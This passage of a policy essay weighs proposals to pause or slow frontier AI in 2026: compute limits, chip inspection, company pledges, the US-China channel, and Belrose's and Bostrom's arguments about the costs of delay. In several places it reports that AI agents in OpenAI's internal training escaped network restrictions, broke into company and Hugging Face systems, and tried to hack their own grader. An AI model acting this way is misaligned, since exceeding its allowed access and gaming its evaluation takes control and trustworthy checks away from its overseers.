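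Regulators could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, based on tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. But each reduction would extend inspections to smaller chip owners. The alternative is to restrict research, as the draft international agreement would. Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a restriction of this kind. Governments could track and interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier, but that would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

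A second difficulty is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of only a few can run it. Developers can also copy the finished model like any other software, and no known method lets one country prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A compute limit therefore has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Otherwise, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which may be prohibitively hard.

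The tools for monitoring chips are also unfinished. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, propose chips with built-in limits on calculation, chips that work only under licence, and a global register of computing power. They concede that some of these are not ready to deploy. Barnett describes a cruder fallback, in which countries switch their AI chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would require little new technology, but it would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI as well as future models. With good monitoring, restraint would require giving up much less, because people could keep using the models they already have.

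The Cold War offers some precedent for intrusive inspection. Under a 1987 agreement, American inspectors could visit Soviet missile sites and Soviet inspectors could visit American ones (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026), and the two countries later monitored nuclear sites under the START treaties. Inspectors can count chips as they can missiles, but rival countries may keep some chips in military facilities that they don't want each other to enter. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, but might if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophe.

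He argues that a government that refuses inspection can change its mind, but that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Waiting for a better political moment therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce. He recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing monitoring tools now, which would not commit them to a halt.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

Events in 2026 also tested whether competitors could agree to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing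 AI progress. The statement was not binding and did not call for a slowdown itself.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In January he had dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was a serious security incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, no human directed the individual steps.

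Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development.

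*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). None of them promised a particular rate of progress. Still, they said publicly that they wanted to slow down, whereas in 2023 Tegmark had reported executives' wish to pause only from private conversations. Public statements help in a coordination game because each company learns what the others would prefer.

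Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed AI development by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. In the same essay, he hoped to gain an extra year or two. If the lead is still close to MIRI's estimate of six months, most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China.

The companies also faced resistance at home. ABC News listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles, along with competition and the profit motive. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their appeal would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. The challenge was fair, given how little the companies had pledged. But a company that slowed down alone might lose customers and investors without making the world much safer, which is why Amodei's second step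 involves the whole industry.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even a weak case could deter companies from discussing limits with one another. Governments could remove much of that fear by explaining which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful.

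OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own initiative from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work when it sees a specific danger. But eleven days is too short to show whether a company would hold back for months while its rivals gained ground, and no outside body had the power to order or extend the pause.

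### What the governments agreed to

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that same month. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel could stop a frightening incident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not oblige either country to limit AI training or admit inspectors.

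China's position is less clear than the race objection assumes. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart about speed. However, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatened humanity. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Neither Chinese statement commits Beijing to restraint, but both suggest that it may be open to it. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could itself propose that both countries slow down.

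In this case, the American president was also an obstacle. The Star reported his refusal in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October, a week after the summit. Amodei had ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, followed by tests before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. An incident channel is more modest than any of these.

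At home, Trump preferred to let the industry regulate itself. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. None of these limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

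### What to limit

On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Halving that pace would only return Anthropic to its earlier rate. The estimate does not measure the effect of the September pledges, since nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without them.

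In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation to pace AI development. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken some first steps towards the other principles, but the proposals did not bind any other company. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

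Barnett argues that steering or slowing AI requires largely the same measures as halting it, because in either case a government has to monitor training and be confident that its rivals are doing the same. If so, the objection that a pause is infeasible also counts against plans to slow or steer AI. A pause might be simpler to verify, since inspectors could look for any training run above a fixed size, whereas to enforce a slowdown they would have to measure how quickly capabilities are growing. But companies and governments would give up less under a slowdown, so they may be readier to agree to one.

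On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal came closer to a means of slowing development than anything in the White House accord, but it was voluntary.

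Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

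## Whether a slowdown would do more harm than good

Many critics expect slowdowns in general to backfire, as Kaplan feared a limit on perplexity would. They accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but think slowing it would make a disaster more likely, or lead to more deaths than it prevented.

In September 2023, some of these critics debated pause supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reported in *Pause For Thought* that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

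### A sudden jump when the pause ends

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), Nora Belrose of the AI research group EleutherAI opposed a pause and argued that almost all the risk of catastrophe comes from sudden leaps in capability. When each system is only a little more powerful than the last, developers have time to notice and correct what goes wrong, and to use older, well-tested systems to help check the new one. A sudden leap leaves them no time for this.

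Belrose thinks a pause would make a sudden leap in AI capabilities more likely. Most proposals in 2023 would have stopped large training runs but let chip makers carry on, so unused computing power would build up, which researchers call an overhang. Developers could use all of that computing power at once when the pause ended. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, or a factor of 16 over ten years and 256 over twenty.

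Those figures leave out two other sources of growth: companies are buying many more chips, and training methods are improving. Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold grows about 2.5 times a year. Suppose the computing power available for training grows at that rate, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the slowest of the rates that Peter Barnett of MIRI cites. Effective compute, which counts both gains together, then grows 7.5 times a year. The overhang after a two-year pause on large training runs depends on what else stops:

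| What continues during the pause | Growth in effective compute after two years |
|---|---|
| Chip supply and research on methods | (2.5 × 3)² ≈ 56 times |
| Research on methods only | 3² = 9 times |
| Neither | None (a factor of 1) |

This is only an illustration. Methods would probably improve more slowly if nobody could test them in large runs, and companies might buy fewer chips. But if methods improved tenfold a year, the first figure would be 625.

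Without a pause, developers would make the same total progress over the same two years, but if they trained a new model every quarter, it would come in eight steps of about 1.7 times each. The pause could combine those eight steps into one.

Governments could lift the pause gradually. Belrose doubts that they would manage it well, and points out that developers catching up would still advance faster than they would have without a pause. In the example, to catch up fully within two years, they would have to multiply effective compute by 56 each year instead of by 7.5. Regulators could avoid this by raising the limit at the normal pace and keeping everyone two years behind what the hardware allows, but the unused capacity would continue to tempt developers to cheat.

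The overhang objection is strongest against a long pause that stops only training. On these assumptions, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left a gap of less than a factor of three. The objection is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which also restricts research and puts chips under inspection. It is also weaker against pacing. Developers who advanced at half the usual rate for two years would leave a gap of a factor of 7.5 rather than 56.

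Belrose also assumed that progress would stay gradual if governments left it alone. That was reasonable in 2023, but if AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, people who fear sudden leaps have a reason to support limiting its pace.

### What the extra time is for

A delay reduces the danger only if people use it well, and Belrose doubted that they would. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thought this work achieved very little and might have spread misleading ideas. She expected research to stall in the same way if a pause confined it to models no stronger than GPT-4.

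Amodei agrees with her about 2023. He writes that a pause then "made little sense", because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he sees today's models as an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

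The OpenAI incident supports that change of view. Besides breaking into other computer systems, the agents tried to hack the one that graded their work. Nobody could have observed this in GPT-4, so Belrose was right that researchers needed stronger models. But she had also found it hard to imagine a much better aligned GPT-4, and took this as a sign that alignment was going well. The incident suggests that success in aligning a weak model is little evidence of success with a strong one. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

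His verdict on 2023 covers only laboratory research, but Grace argues that time helps in other ways. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift as quickly as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. A one-year delay gives the world eight billion more person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to start tracking chips or writing laws, neither of which requires a better AI model.

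Amodei reversed his position between January and September 2026 because of the behaviour and speed of newer systems, which a pause would have postponed. His reversal shows how much can change in eight months, but time alone may persuade fewer people than Grace hopes.

If developers can delay for only a limited time, they have to choose when to do it. Grace presents, without endorsing, the argument that a developer with a small lead should wait to use it, because safety research may work better on more advanced AI. Alexander describes a similar idea, a "surgical pause", in which the West would stop just before it built dangerous AI. If China were two years behind, the pause would last just under two years. He warns, however, that nobody may know when that point has come or how large the lead is.

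Stopping also takes preparation. One supporter of an early pause pointed out during the 2023 debate that a government would have to win over the public, pass laws, reach international agreements and keep models from leaking. A government that began only when a test showed danger might finish too late. But governments can do most of that work while training continues, so the need to prepare isn't by itself a reason to stop training early. The objection that a pause wastes time is strong against an early pause used mainly for technical research, but weak once the models are informative and the institutions are ready.

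### The people who would die waiting

Delay does harm even if everyone uses the time well. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved many of them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He gives AI's benefits as one reason to reject a pause.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the chance of disaster is x, launching now gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, compared with 40 for never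 launching, so launching is better if x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that threshold would be 33 per cent.

Most supporters of a pause don't want to wait for ever, so a second model, in which people choose when to launch, is more relevant. Each year, safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage, but one person in forty dies. It is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. These are some of the resulting delays:

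| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, long delays are worthwhile only when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, a long delay is unnecessary. The risk at the best launch date can still be high. When research cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year, that date comes once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 per cent.

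The answers depend heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom also tries discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year, as economists often do. This raises the best delay from zero to 29 years if the initial risk is 50 per cent and research cuts it by 1 per cent a year.

The assumed death rate matters even more. If one person in forty died each year, there would be about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. People do have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come towards the end of that period and not at a steady rate, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With the actual death rate in the same formula, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

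Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time until developers can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) from any pause before they deploy it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for another year, after which progress slows again. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause before deployment is about 16 months. If people could also choose how soon AGI arrived, they would do best to build it at once and then pause for 16 months.

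The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured, and on developers being able to hold a finished AGI safely while they study it. If a system can do serious harm before release, which is when the OpenAI incident happened, a pause before deployment comes too late.

Bostrom's paper also faces a moral objection, because it counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls the paper reckless, raises this objection in *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026). Extinction would also prevent every later life, whereas a delay would only postpone the benefits for people not yet born. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, for someone who counts those lives, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. The main drawback of waiting is then the risk that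 something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. Binder (2021) weighed the dangers this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

Häggström adds that most people would not accept a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, let alone a 95 per cent chance. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Even with that consent, the decision would affect people unequally, because, as Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he says his analysis does not by itself support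 any particular policy.

Every slowdown loses some of AI's benefits, in proportion to how long it lasts. But a pause need not stop all medical progress. Grace suggests that people could use narrower AI systems against ageing and disease without building AGI, and the treaty proposals would let people keep using existing models. Bostrom replies that new treatments take years to test and distribute. But he agrees that if medicine developed without superintelligence sharply reduced deaths, it could be worth waiting much longer for superintelligence.

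### Who would gain from a pause

A pause might also give the lead to developers who are less cautious or less open. Belrose expects that if only some Western countries stopped, the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, while other governments raced to get ahead. Illegal laboratories might rent computing power abroad. An AI safety researcher who replied to Grace's essay feared that, even within one country, public pressure might restrain the companies that talk openly about the dangers of AGI but miss those that say they are only building useful tools. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where the public would see less of it.

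Supporters of a pause mostly accept that one country stopping alone is not enough. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with David Manheim that a pause should rest on a multilateral agreement. Others defended a national pause as a stopgap while countries negotiated one. Belrose answered that supporters could not assume the stopgap would lead to an agreement, and had to say whether it would be worse than no pause if it didn't.

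Whether a pause would do more harm than good depends mainly on how far ahead the pausing side is. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. The fear that reckless developers would win is therefore a strong reason not to pause alone for longer than one's lead, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause that the main rivals share and can verify.

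Belrose also opposes a global pause, because she thinks the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. She cites Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the debate and later co-founded Mechanize. He argued that as training became cheaper, enforcers would have to watch more and more people. By his estimate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft would ban training, cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computation has halved every two or three years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $60,000 after ten years, even if methods didn't improve. He thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, though he was unsure.

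The danger he describes grows with the length of the pause. For a year or two, inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and large data centres, but after several decades they might have to search small offices and homes. One participant in the debate replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. That is plausible while they still have the choice, so there is good reason to limit an inspectorate's powers from the start. Racing to build AI carries a similar danger, since whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain more power than any inspectorate.

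A temporary pause might also become permanent. Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end. One of his examples was Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Germany had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002, however, so the moratorium largely revived an old policy. Barnett also argued that if developers had to prove an AI safe before a pause could end, this might take decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even from close examination.

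Grace finds the fear that research would never restart so "wild" that she can hardly answer it, and expects any delay to be finite by default. Bostrom takes the fear more seriously, comparing officials who keep postponing the launch to a swimmer who never enters the cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing. Commercial demand for AI makes a lasting halt less likely than it was for human cloning, but a strong global treaty would hold that demand back, as intended.

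The risk that a pause becomes permanent therefore applies mainly to prohibitions such as MIRI's, which end only when somebody meets a demanding safety test. Governments could reduce this risk by giving a pause a fixed term and requiring a new vote to renew it. But the pause might then end before the safety research had succeeded, which Yudkowsky expects would be fatal.
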